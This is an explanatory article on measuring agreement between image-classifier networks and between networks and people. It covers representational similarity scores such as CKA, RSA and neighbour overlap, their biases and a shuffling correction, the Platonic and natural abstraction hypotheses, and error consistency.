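# Do Comparable Image Networks Agree with Each Other, and with People?

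## What it means for image networks to agree with each other and with people

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the main thing in it, such as "dog" or "teapot". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using a large collection of labelled pictures. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that, by some measures, the best networks outscore the best individual people on ImageNet.

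An accuracy score counts right answers. Two networks with the same score may have reached their answers in different ways, and so may a network and a person. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have therefore compared networks with each other and with people on more than accuracy.

### From a photograph to a class score

A network processes an image in stages called layers. The first layer multiplies the pixels' brightness and colour values by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. Just before the network's final output, the image has become a single list of numbers, often a few hundred to a few thousand long, which is the network's representation of the image. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the more similar two images' lists are, the closer their points lie.

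The last step turns the representation into class scores. If $z$ is the representation, the score for category $k$ is

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights for that category and $b_k$ is a constant. Researchers call these scores logits. A further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. Everything the answer depends on has to pass through $z$: two photographs with the same representation get the same label, however different they look to a person.

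Researchers have some choice in which list to treat as a network's representation. Muttenthaler, Dippel and their co-authors compared networks with human judgements of similarity, and for ordinary classifiers they tried both the list just before the output and the class scores. In networks with the standard training objective, which rewards a high probability on the correct label, the class scores came closer to the human judgements. In networks with other objectives, the earlier list often did better. Layers further back did worse. An agreement figure therefore applies to a particular layer of a particular network.

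Most such comparisons use pretrained networks, whose developers have already trained them and published the weights. A researcher downloads the weights, runs a new set of images through the network without changing them, and records the outputs. This takes little compute, but the researcher inherits every decision the developers made about data, design and training, and networks usually differ in several of those decisions at once.

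### Four ways for networks to be comparable

Networks are comparable when they are similar enough that a researcher can trace a difference between them to whatever varied. How similar they must be depends on the question.

The strictest comparison is between networks that share the same design, data and training settings but start from different random weights, which is enough to make the trained networks differ. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained one design ten times on a set of small pictures in ten categories, changing only the starting weights. All ten networks classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of images correctly. They then ran 1,000 test images through each network and measured the distance between every pair of images in each layer. The ten networks were highly similar in the first layer, but in the last, the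 distances in one network accounted for only 44% of the variation in the distances in another. For a second design, the figure was 71%. Agreement between networks fell about as much as it did when they were trained on entirely different photographs of the same categories.

The ten networks placed the categories in much the same layout, with 88% shared variation between category averages. They differed in where they placed individual pictures within each category, which training for correct labels hardly constrains. Reruns also matter for looser comparisons, such as those between different designs. If changing only the random start can cut the shared variation to 44%, a figure of 44% between two designs is no evidence that design made the difference.

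A second kind of comparison keeps the data and task fixed and changes the architecture (the layout of the layers). For example, a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to the others. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) uses 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet pictures. A third kind of comparison keeps the architecture fixed and changes the training objective or dataset. For this, the paper also uses nine networks with the same architecture, trained on different tasks, including naming objects, detecting how far a picture had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs.

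The two designs can lead to different conclusions about what matters. Muttenthaler, Dippel and their co-authors found that networks with different architectures and the same objective matched human similarity judgements about equally well, although their ImageNet scores differed considerably. Networks with the same architecture and different objectives differed substantially in how well they matched those judgements. But Chen and Bonner found much the same result in both of their sets of networks. Most of the directions along which images vary inside one network had no counterpart in the others, and a small group of shared directions matched activity in the human visual cortex. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and Bonner asked which parts of a representation recur across networks. The objective can leave those parts in place while changing how much weight they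 carry in the overall arrangement of images, which is what similarity judgements test.

In the loosest sense, image networks are comparable if they have similar accuracy. Accuracy is easy to look up, but networks that match on it may differ in nearly everything else. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets (2024)* sorts 64 vision networks by objective, training data, architecture and size, and warns that these attributes often go together across the available networks. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a network agrees with people. Across the networks that Muttenthaler, Dippel and their co-authors tested, ImageNet accuracy and agreement with human similarity judgements were almost uncorrelated (0.099).

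### What to compare, and with whom

Researchers can make three comparisons between two networks. They can check whether the networks arrange images in the same way, so that images close together in one are close together in the other. They can check whether the networks get the same images wrong. They can also use attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image influenced the output, to check whether the same regions drive the answer in both.

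People can be compared with networks in each of these ways too, although researchers can't read a person's representation of an image directly as a list of numbers. To study how people arrange images, psychologists use the odd-one-out task, in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is easy for cat, dog and candelabra but harder for knife, table and candelabra. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as the odd one out. To compare errors, they have people and networks label the same images. To compare regions, they collect human importance maps, which record the parts of a picture that people chose, looked at or needed to recognise the object.

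Each count then gives three agreement figures: how closely two networks match (model–model), how closely a network matches people (model–human), and how closely people match one another (human–human). The model–human figure is hard to interpret without the human–human one. On the odd-one-out task, 25 people judged each of 1,000 sets of three pictures. Their disagreements imply that even a perfect model could match individual human choices only about 67% of the time, a limit known as the noise ceiling. Guessing would match 33% of the time, so a network that matched people on half the sets would be about midway between guessing and the best possible result.

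Two networks can agree with each other more than they agree with people, as an invented example shows. Suppose two networks each look at 100 photographs of dogs. Both answer "dog" for the same 90 and fail on the same ten, which all show dogs with freshly clipped coats. People recognize the dog in all 100. Both networks' attribution maps highlight the fur, while people who are asked which part they need mark the head. On a scale where 1 means identical maps, the two networks overlap at 0.8, each network overlaps with people at 0.2, and two groups of people overlap at 0.7.

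Networks and people identify dogs differently, with an overlap of only 0.2. A researcher who saw only the 0.8 overlap between networks could miss this and conclude that fur is what identifies a dog. The gap is real because people consistently focus on the head, overlapping with each other at 0.7. If people overlapped with each other at only 0.25, a network at 0.2 would be doing nearly as well as another person. The area being scored also matters. If the pictures contained a lot of lawn and sky and the researcher scored overlap over the whole frame, the score for networks and people would rise, but only because all the maps avoid the lawn and sky.

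The fur example is invented, but it illustrates a real tendency. Classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on surface texture and less on object shape than people do, although larger datasets and some changes to training reduce the difference. Their errors also differ from people's and tend to overlap more with those of other networks.

### Why researchers and users ask

Psychologists were asking about agreement long before neural networks existed. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work across psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, traces the problem back to John Locke, who wondered whether one could ever tell if two people experience colour differently. Psychologists usually infer what is in the mind from patterns of behaviour, and the same methods can be applied to machines. A network that matched people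 closely would be a valuable model of human vision, because an experimenter can change its architecture or its training pictures and rerun the experiment. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, for example, used networks to separate the effects of architecture and experience on how artificial vision comes to resemble human vision.

For this purpose, the variation between reruns is a serious problem. Mehrer and his co-authors concluded that neuroscientists may need to draw their inferences from groups of networks instead of a single one. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, show in a case study how human bias can also affect the interpretation of such experiments, since researchers tend to take their own perception as the reference point. They also distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a visual task from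 those that are necessary, since a network and a person may solve the same task by different means.

Agreement also matters in practice. Engineers often combine several networks so that one can make up for another's mistakes, and this works poorly if the networks all fail on the same images.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people who get no explanation expect an AI system to decide as they would. On this theory, people who see an attribution map compare it with the explanation they would have given, and adjust their expectations according to how similar the two are. The theory matched participants' predictions about the AI in a study of image classification. In the invented case, a user who saw a map centred on the dog's head would probably assume that the network recognises dogs as people do, and would expect it to recognise a clipped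 poodle.

Agreement between a network's map and a human one supports that inference only as far as the map accurately describes the network, a property researchers call fidelity. A map can be plausible, meaning it looks right to people, without being faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that use explanations to steer what a network relies on. Some of the methods improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. Another made networks more robust to changes in a misleading shortcut in the pictures and more inclined to rely on the foreground, but lowered the fidelity score.

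### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have a broader reason to care about this agreement. Alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that discards most of a thing's detail and keeps what one needs to predict its effects elsewhere. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all one needs to predict its effect on the rest of a machine. If people and machines settle on the same summaries, it should be easier to find human concepts inside an AI system and direct the system at them.

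*the natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence* divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: the physical world abstracts well, so that the information relevant far away from a system is much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these smaller summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive systems can be expected to arrive at these abstractions.

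Comparing image networks reveals little about abstractability, which concerns the world more than the observer. Measuring agreement between models tests convergence, at least among networks, while testing human-compatibility requires a comparison with people. *Natural Abstractions*, a later analysis of Wentworth's work, similarly distinguishes the claim that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions from the claim that humans and machine-learning models both use them. It adds that people may not use some natural abstractions. The fur in the invented example could be one of these, a regularity that any network trained on dog photographs will find but that people pass over in favour of the head.

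Two networks' maps can correlate at 0.9 with each other while neither correlates with the human map at all. Two networks that each correlate at 0.7 with the human map also need not correlate with each other, because one may match people on the ears and the other on the muzzle. Higher correlations with the human map would guarantee some correlation between the networks.

Networks can converge without having learned anything. Chen and Bonner ran photographs through 20 networks with random, untrained weights and found that some directions of variation recurred in all of them, because photographs have statistical regularities that survive random filtering. These shared directions matched human brain activity much less well than the ones that trained networks share. Among trained networks, agreement with each other seems more closely linked to agreement with people. In *Characterizing universal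 object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) report that networks with more widely shared dimensions also predict human similarity judgements better. This link is an empirical finding, and the hypothesis could have been right about convergence without it.

It is not entirely clear what would count as evidence against human-compatibility. Texture is the obvious candidate, since networks and people seem to rely on different things. A defender could reply that weaker networks pass through a stage of confused abstractions, and that their concepts become more human as they approach human ability. The correlation of 0.099 between accuracy and human agreement gives this little support, at least over the range of networks tested. A defender could also reply that the hypothesis predicts human-like abstractions only in systems with similar prior knowledge, and that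 a million labelled still photographs are very different from what a child learns from. This reply has more support, since networks trained on pictures paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, came substantially closer to human judgements. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any remaining mismatch to the training data. A fair test has to vary the data while holding everything else fixed, and few pretrained networks differ only in their data.

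## Measuring how alike two networks' internal representations are

Researchers can compare two networks' representations by measuring how similar every pair of images is inside each network, then comparing the two sets of similarities. They can't compare the representations of a photograph number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers and another 2,048, and even when the lengths match, the seventeenth number in one has no particular connection with the seventeenth in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used the pairwise method in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Neuroscientists were already using it with brain recordings to compare brain areas, individuals and species, and most later work on networks follows the same plan.

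### From photographs to a score

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick the networks.
2. Pick a set of $n$ images and run all of them through each network.
3. Record one layer's output for every image. This gives a table for each network, $X$ for one and $Y$ for the other, with a row for each image and a column for each number in the list.
4. Within each network, work out how similar (or how far apart) every two images are. The result is a square matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns.
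5. Compare the two matrices and report a single score.

Researchers usually compare layers near the end of the networks. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Laure Ciernik and colleagues used the layer just before the output for networks trained on labels. For networks that learn from unlabelled pictures (self-supervised training), for example by filling in hidden patches, they used the layer that averages over the whole picture. For networks trained on pictures with captions (image-text networks), they used the output of the part that processes pictures. A full ImageNet comparison is impractical because the matrix grows with the square of the number of images, but they found that a varied subset of 10,000 images gave accurate scores.

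Researchers differ mainly in how they compare the matrices. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) describes a representation by its matrix of distances between images, which shows the distinctions it emphasises and the ones it plays down (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). A common way to compare two networks is to rank all the pairs of images from closest to farthest in each network and correlate the rankings. A score of 1 means that both networks put the pairs in the same order.

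Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities and keeps their sizes as well as their order. In the linear version, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from $X$ and $Y$, which is the centring, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

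where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The formula works on columns, but Kornblith and his co-authors showed that the top line equals what one gets by multiplying the two image-by-image matrices entry by entry and adding up. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each written out as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1.

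CKA stays the same if all of a network's points are rotated together or the whole arrangement is enlarged, but it changes if some directions are stretched more than others. Earlier scores ignored such stretching too, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score of that kind gives every network the same result once the lists have as many entries as there are images. In their tests, CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, where the older scores failed. By 2022 it had become a popular way of comparing layers, training runs and architectures (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022). RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, but Williams (2025) showed that they become equivalent if RSA also includes a centring step.

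Nearest-neighbour overlap discards nearly all of the matrix. For each image $i$, the researcher lists its $k$ closest images in one network, $N_X(i)$, and in the other, $N_Y(i)$, and counts how many appear in both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

How far away the neighbours are makes no difference to this score, and neither does the arrangement of everything outside the two short lists.

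### Six images, three different answers

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Two networks process images of three dogs and three teapots, and each network represents an image by a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0 | 0 | collie | poodle |
| Collie | 1 | 3 | beagle | poodle |
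| Poodle | 3 | 1 | collie | beagle |
| China teapot | 10 | 10 | glass teapot | tin teapot |
| Glass teapot | 11 | 13 | china teapot | tin teapot |
| Tin teapot | 13 | 11 | glass teapot | china teapot |

Both networks put the dogs at one end and the teapots at the other. With one number per image, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns, which is 0.90. RSA is lower, at 0.73, because ranking counts every change of order equally, including changes among the long dog-to-teapot distances that hardly alter the layout. Nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 0, since no image has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. With $k=2$ it is 1, because the two closest images to any dog are always the other two dogs.

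A researcher could therefore report that these networks are almost identical or that they have nothing in common, and each report would be correct about some aspect of their representations. CKA depends mostly on the largest differences among the images, which here separate dogs from teapots. The overlap depends on $k$, and the useful value of $k$ depends on how fine a distinction the researcher wants to test. Networks trained on labels can easily agree on the broad groups, as Mehrer and his co-authors found with their ten reruns, so a high CKA on a varied set of photographs may be weak evidence that the networks arrange individual dogs similarly.

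### Choosing the networks

Comparing a large, mixed collection of pretrained networks takes less work than training new ones, and a pattern that holds across dozens of designs is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared 78 image networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and Ciernik and colleagues compared 64. But released networks differ in several ways at once. In the set of 64, only image-text networks had trained on the very largest datasets, and none of those networks had trained on ImageNet. Every network trained on the larger, 21,000-category version of ImageNet had learned from labels. If the image-text networks resemble one another, we can't tell from this collection whether the captions or the number of pictures made them alike.

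The alternative is to train a family of networks and vary one thing at a time. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained eight variants of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch. Five ranged in size from 21 million to 7 billion weights and were trained on the same 1.7 billion images, mostly of the kind people take and post online. The other three each had 300 million weights and were trained for equally long on 10 million images, which were everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope pictures of cells for the third.

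The researchers compared each variant with human brain recordings, not with the other variants. The recordings came from eight people who viewed natural scenes in a brain scanner and four who viewed pictures of objects while sensors recorded their brains' magnetic fields. For each network, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the recordings from the network's representation, then correlated its predictions with recordings they had held back. This test is more lenient than CKA because the fitting can stretch or shrink any direction in the representation to match the recordings.

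Network size, length of training and type of image each affected how well the networks matched the brain. Averaged over the brain, the correlation for the largest network rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and reached half its final value after only about 2% of the training. Growing the network from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the final score only from 0.096 to 0.107, mostly through gains in higher-level regions of the cortex. All three image types improved the match, but everyday photographs improved it most, both in the first visual area and in a prefrontal region. Those three networks differed only in the type of image they were trained on, so that must have caused the difference.

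A mixed collection cannot support that last inference. The controlled family is narrower, however, because all eight variants share one architecture and one training objective, and Raugel and colleagues say it remains open whether other architectures and objectives would behave the same way. The two designs are therefore useful together, since a controlled family can show what produces the patterns that a collection shows to be common.

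### Choosing the images

The similarity score for two networks depends on the images used to compare them. Ciernik and colleagues tested how much the images matter by computing linear CKA for every pair of their 64 networks on each of 23 image sets, which ranged from ImageNet photographs to flowers, textures, aircraft and medical scans. Scores rarely carried over from one set to another, and two networks could be similar on one set but very different on another. Pairs with middling similarity varied the most. RSA and a more local version of CKA gave similar results.

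They then checked whether networks A and B, if more alike than A and C on one set of images, were also more alike on another. For every two image sets, they correlated the similarity scores of all network pairs. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So the ordering of pairs is mostly stable, but much less so for some combinations of image sets. The aircraft and medical scan sets correlated poorly with almost all the others.

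The networks' training objective affected this stability more than architecture or size did. Self-supervised networks kept their relative similarities most consistent from one image set to another, even when compared with networks of other kinds. Networks trained on labels were the least stable, especially in their similarities to image-text networks. Image-text networks were the most similar to one another. The researchers suggest that labels and captions teach a network particular categories, making its representation less dependable on pictures that don't fit them. Another possible explanation, which their data cannot exclude, is that the layer they read from self-supervised networks may lie further from the networks' final task. Because objective and training data overlap heavily in the collection, part of the apparent effect of the objective could also be an effect of the data.

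For the comparison with people, similarity between networks should be measured on the same pictures the people saw. A CKA of 0.8 on ImageNet photographs is weak evidence that the same two networks represent pictures of flowers similarly, and even weaker evidence for pictures of tissue samples.

### How unrelated networks come to look alike

CKA can be high even when two networks have nothing in common. If each network gives every image a list of $d$ random numbers, their CKA over $n$ images is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 images and 1,024 numbers per image, the score is about 0.5, and with eight times as many numbers as images it is nearly 0.9. Long random lists are nearly uncorrelated, so in both networks each image is similar mainly to itself. The diagonals of the two similarity matrices therefore match, and CKA counts this as agreement.

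Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analysed this effect and found that real networks with wider layers can also score as more alike simply because of their width. If the number of images stays fixed and the layers grow wider, linear CKA drifts towards 1 whatever the true level of agreement. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much safer because its chance level doesn't depend on width. That level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 images. RSA also stayed near zero in their tests with random numbers.

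Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare all of them and report the highest score. For two networks with 24 layers each, that means 576 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance. In a simulation with random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Large networks tend to be both wider and deeper than small ones, so the two inflations add up when researchers test whether networks become more alike as they grow, the comparison that interests people most.

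Untrained networks can also look alike. When the same team fed identical random inputs to pairs of unrelated networks with random weights, raw CKA rose with the networks' width.

### Correcting the score by shuffling the images

The proposed remedy is to measure how high the score would be if the two networks were unrelated, and to count only the part of the actual score above that level. This works for any similarity score.

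1. Compute the score for the two tables $X$ and $Y$ in the usual way. Call it $s$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that one network's beagle sits opposite the other network's teapot. Each network's own arrangement of points stays as it was, with the same width and the same clusters. Only the link between the two networks has gone.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat with new shuffles at least 200 times.
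4. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order and read off a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the bottom.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

When a researcher reports the highest score among many pairs of layers, each shuffle has to repeat that search. Each shuffle puts the images in one new order for all of the second network's layers, and the researcher records the highest score over all pairs. These highest scores set the threshold. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gives an inflated result.

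The dogs and teapots example shows the effect of this correction. Its six images can be paired in only 720 ways, so it is possible to test them all. Of these pairings, 32 give a CKA of 0.90 or more, the threshold is 0.88, and the corrected score is 0.17. One shuffle in ten keeps the two groups of three intact or swaps them whole, and every such shuffle gives a CKA of at least 0.78 and a perfect two-neighbour overlap. Six images in two groups are therefore too few to show much, even though the raw score made the representations look nearly identical.

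In simulations, the method detected similarity between unrelated networks no more than the intended 5% of the time, and it still detected real similarity once the shared signal was strong enough. Its results also closely matched those of a formula that other researchers had derived specifically to remove the bias in CKA. The method mainly requires that the images be interchangeable. Photographs that come in batches, such as several frames from one video, need to be shuffled in a way that keeps the batches together.

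Shuffling corrects for agreement that would arise by chance between unrelated arrangements, but not for the kind of similarity that Chen and Bonner found among untrained networks given the same photographs. That similarity is tied to the particular images, so it disappears when the rows are shuffled, and the corrected score still includes it. Testing whether the networks *learned* to agree requires a comparison with untrained networks of the same design. Such a baseline can be large: the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.03 against the brain, a third of its score after training.

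### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers have recently taken so much care over these scores because of a bold 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and even kinds of data are converging on one representation. They named the idea after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this account, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will end up with a statistical model of that world.

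They gave several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best one, if a single best one exists.

They sorted the collection of 78 image networks by how well their representations transferred to a range of other visual tasks. They then measured how much the networks' sets of ten or so nearest neighbours overlapped on photographs of places. Networks that transferred well were more alike than networks that transferred badly. To compare image networks with language models, they used Wikipedia pictures and captions, and checked whether pictures that were neighbours for the image network had captions that were neighbours for the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely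 it matched the image networks.

The result depended on the score. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) that the 2024 paper itself reported only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" when it used CKA. The link between similarity and performance also depended on the images. Ciernik and her co-authors found that networks with similar representations had similar accuracy on image sets confined to one subject, such as flowers. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations. Varied photographs seem to allow several good strategies, perhaps because a network can use the background as well as the object.

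Gröger and colleagues then used the shuffling correction to test the trend directly. They repeated the picture-and-caption comparison with 1,024 pairs and all 204 combinations of 17 image networks and 12 language models. For each score, they measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's ability, before and after the correction.

| Score | Correlation with ability, before | After |
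|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (rotate one arrangement onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of networks, but the pattern is still clear. Scores that depend on the overall arrangement lost most of their trend, while the neighbour score kept it. The correction removed most of the evidence that the overall arrangements of image networks and language models grow more alike as the models improve. It did not show that the two are unrelated, because all 204 combinations still had more similarity than chance on both kinds of score. The team proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other.

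These tests paired image networks with language models, and the correction has not been tested in the same way on pairs of image networks. The 2024 finding about 78 image networks is probably safer than the caption result was under CKA, because it used neighbour overlap, whose chance level is tiny.

Bangachev and colleagues dispute part of the diagnosis because the argument about width rests on random numbers, and trained representations are far from random. In a wider layer, a network can keep the directions for different features closer to right angles, so the features interfere with each other less. In 30 models, the researchers found this improvement in the learned feature directions but not in the raw representations. Greater width might therefore really make networks more alike. Both effects could easily be present. But shuffling should destroy any real gain in similarity, and the corrected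 CKA scores suggest that any such gain is limited.

### What converges

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the contrast between nearby and overall structure confuses two differences between neighbour overlap and CKA. Besides measuring structure at a smaller scale, neighbour overlap uses only which images are related, whereas CKA uses how strongly they are related. To separate the two differences, they built a score for overall structure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the images. With $n$ images the tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the example with dogs and teapots, network A links the beagle to the collie, the collie to the poodle, the poodle to the china teapot, and so on.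 Network B shares two of the five links, so the score is 0.4.

On the same 204 combinations, this score rose with model size after correction, much as neighbour overlap did. The two measures ranked the combinations almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). Agreement on which images are related therefore extends beyond immediate neighbours.

They next tested whether the networks also agreed on distances, giving each shared link less weight the more its length differed between networks. About 85% of the neighbour score remained under a mild penalty. A penalty ten times stricter, which cuts a link's weight to below 0.4 when its length differs by 10%, left 39%, and one a hundred times stricter left 6%. The tree score fell at nearly the same rate. The drop alone proves little, because a stricter test has to give a lower score, but the rise with model size also flattened out, which is more informative.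 Pairs of videos and captions showed the same pattern. Because this work reuses the images and networks of the shuffling study, it refines the interpretation of those data more than it adds independent support.

Bangachev and his co-authors suggest why relations might converge when distances don't. They propose that a representation is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the image, such as fur, a handle or an indoor setting. An image has the same attributes whichever network processes it, but the weight and direction each attribute gets depend on the network's design and training. Two images that share many attributes will then be neighbours in any good network, though their exact distance will vary.

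They tested this by training sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The rewritten versions often matched better across models than the originals did. Subtracting the average representation and scaling each one to the same length also raised agreement consistently, which suggests that some of the apparent difference between networks is a removable offset. They also claim that agreement is higher for things that are common in the training data, but they showed this only for English words in language models, so it is still a conjecture for pictures. These scores all describe the representation as a whole, whereas researchers studying universal dimensions look for particular directions that recur across networks.

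Theory does not guarantee convergence either. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network, made of linear layers inside a larger system, in which separately trained copies can reach perfectly matching representations. But most of the solutions that minimise this network's training loss do not match, so if trained networks do converge, something in the training process must favour the matching ones.

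Even if every score agreed, a philosophical objection would remain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariation cannot settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a pattern of numbers appears whenever a network sees a dog, it could stand for "dogs" or for "dogs or anything else with that coat", and the numbers are identical on a set of pictures where the two always occur together. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to look at representations through the tasks they serve, where the two readings can give different results, as they did for the clipped dogs in the fur example.

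## Measuring whether networks and people make the same mistakes

To compare mistakes, researchers show the same photographs to two networks, or to a network and a person, and check whether both get the same ones wrong. This is simpler than comparing the networks' internal representations with scores such as CKA, which don't show how either network finally labels an image and can't be applied directly to a person.

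The idea comes from hearing research, where David Green argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict how people respond to each stimulus, not only how often they are right on average. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied this idea to image classifiers, using a measure it called error consistency.

### From shared mistakes to a score

Two observers, A and B, each a network or a person, label the same images, and the researcher records only whether each answer was right. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of images on which A and B were both right or both wrong.

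Observed agreement mostly reflects accuracy. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of the images even if they never fail on the same one. The researcher therefore works out how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, that is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

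For two observers at 95%, it comes to $0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905$. Error consistency is the agreement above this level, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters. Suppose the two observers at 95% label 1,000 images with this result:

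| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 925 | 25 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 25 |

The two observers agree on 950 of the 1,000 images, 45 more than the 905 expected by chance. Perfect agreement would have been 95 more than chance, and 45 is 47% of 95, so $\kappa$ is about 0.47. Each observer makes 50 errors and shares half of them with the other, whereas unrelated observers would share two or three. If they shared none, $\kappa$ would be −0.05. If both observers were right only 70% of the time, the same observed agreement of 0.95 would give a $\kappa$ of 0.88, because the agreement expected by chance would be only 0.58.

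A kappa of 0 means that two observers' errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. Geirhos and his co-authors treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy. Observers who consistently fail on different images can't be solving the task in the same way, but those who fail on the same images may share a strategy or may just have seen the same badly blurred photographs. Kappa corrects for how often the observers fail, but not for images that almost anyone would get wrong.

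The score also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a network labels a bear as a dog and a person labels the same bear as an oven, they count as agreeing.

### Why accuracy still matters

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ more concretely in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They prove that if B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy, $\kappa$ equals the fraction copied. In the example, B behaves as if it had copied A on 47% of the images.

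This reading holds when the two accuracies are equal. When they differ, the copied fraction is multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch, and $\kappa$ has an upper limit below 1. Suppose a person gets 75% of the images right and a network gets 90%, so chance agreement is 0.70. Even if the person missed every image that the network missed, the two would still differ on the 15% that only the person missed. Observed agreement could be at most 0.85, and $\kappa$ at most 0.5. In the extreme case, an observer who is always right has a $\kappa$ of 0 with anyone who makes a mistake.

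The correction for chance therefore doesn't make the score independent of accuracy, and a low value can mean that two observers fail on different images or that one fails much more often. Klein and colleagues found that the mismatch factor disappears when the people used as the reference are right on exactly half of the images. This is one reason researchers rarely use clean photographs, since people and good networks get nearly all of those right, which leaves few errors to compare. Most studies use distorted or stripped-down pictures instead, though researchers can also synthesise images that make networks disagree.

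### Networks fail together

The 2020 study used human answers from an earlier experiment, in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures were line drawings, filled black silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The researchers ran the same pictures through 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and converted each network's 1,000 categories into the 16 that people had chosen from.

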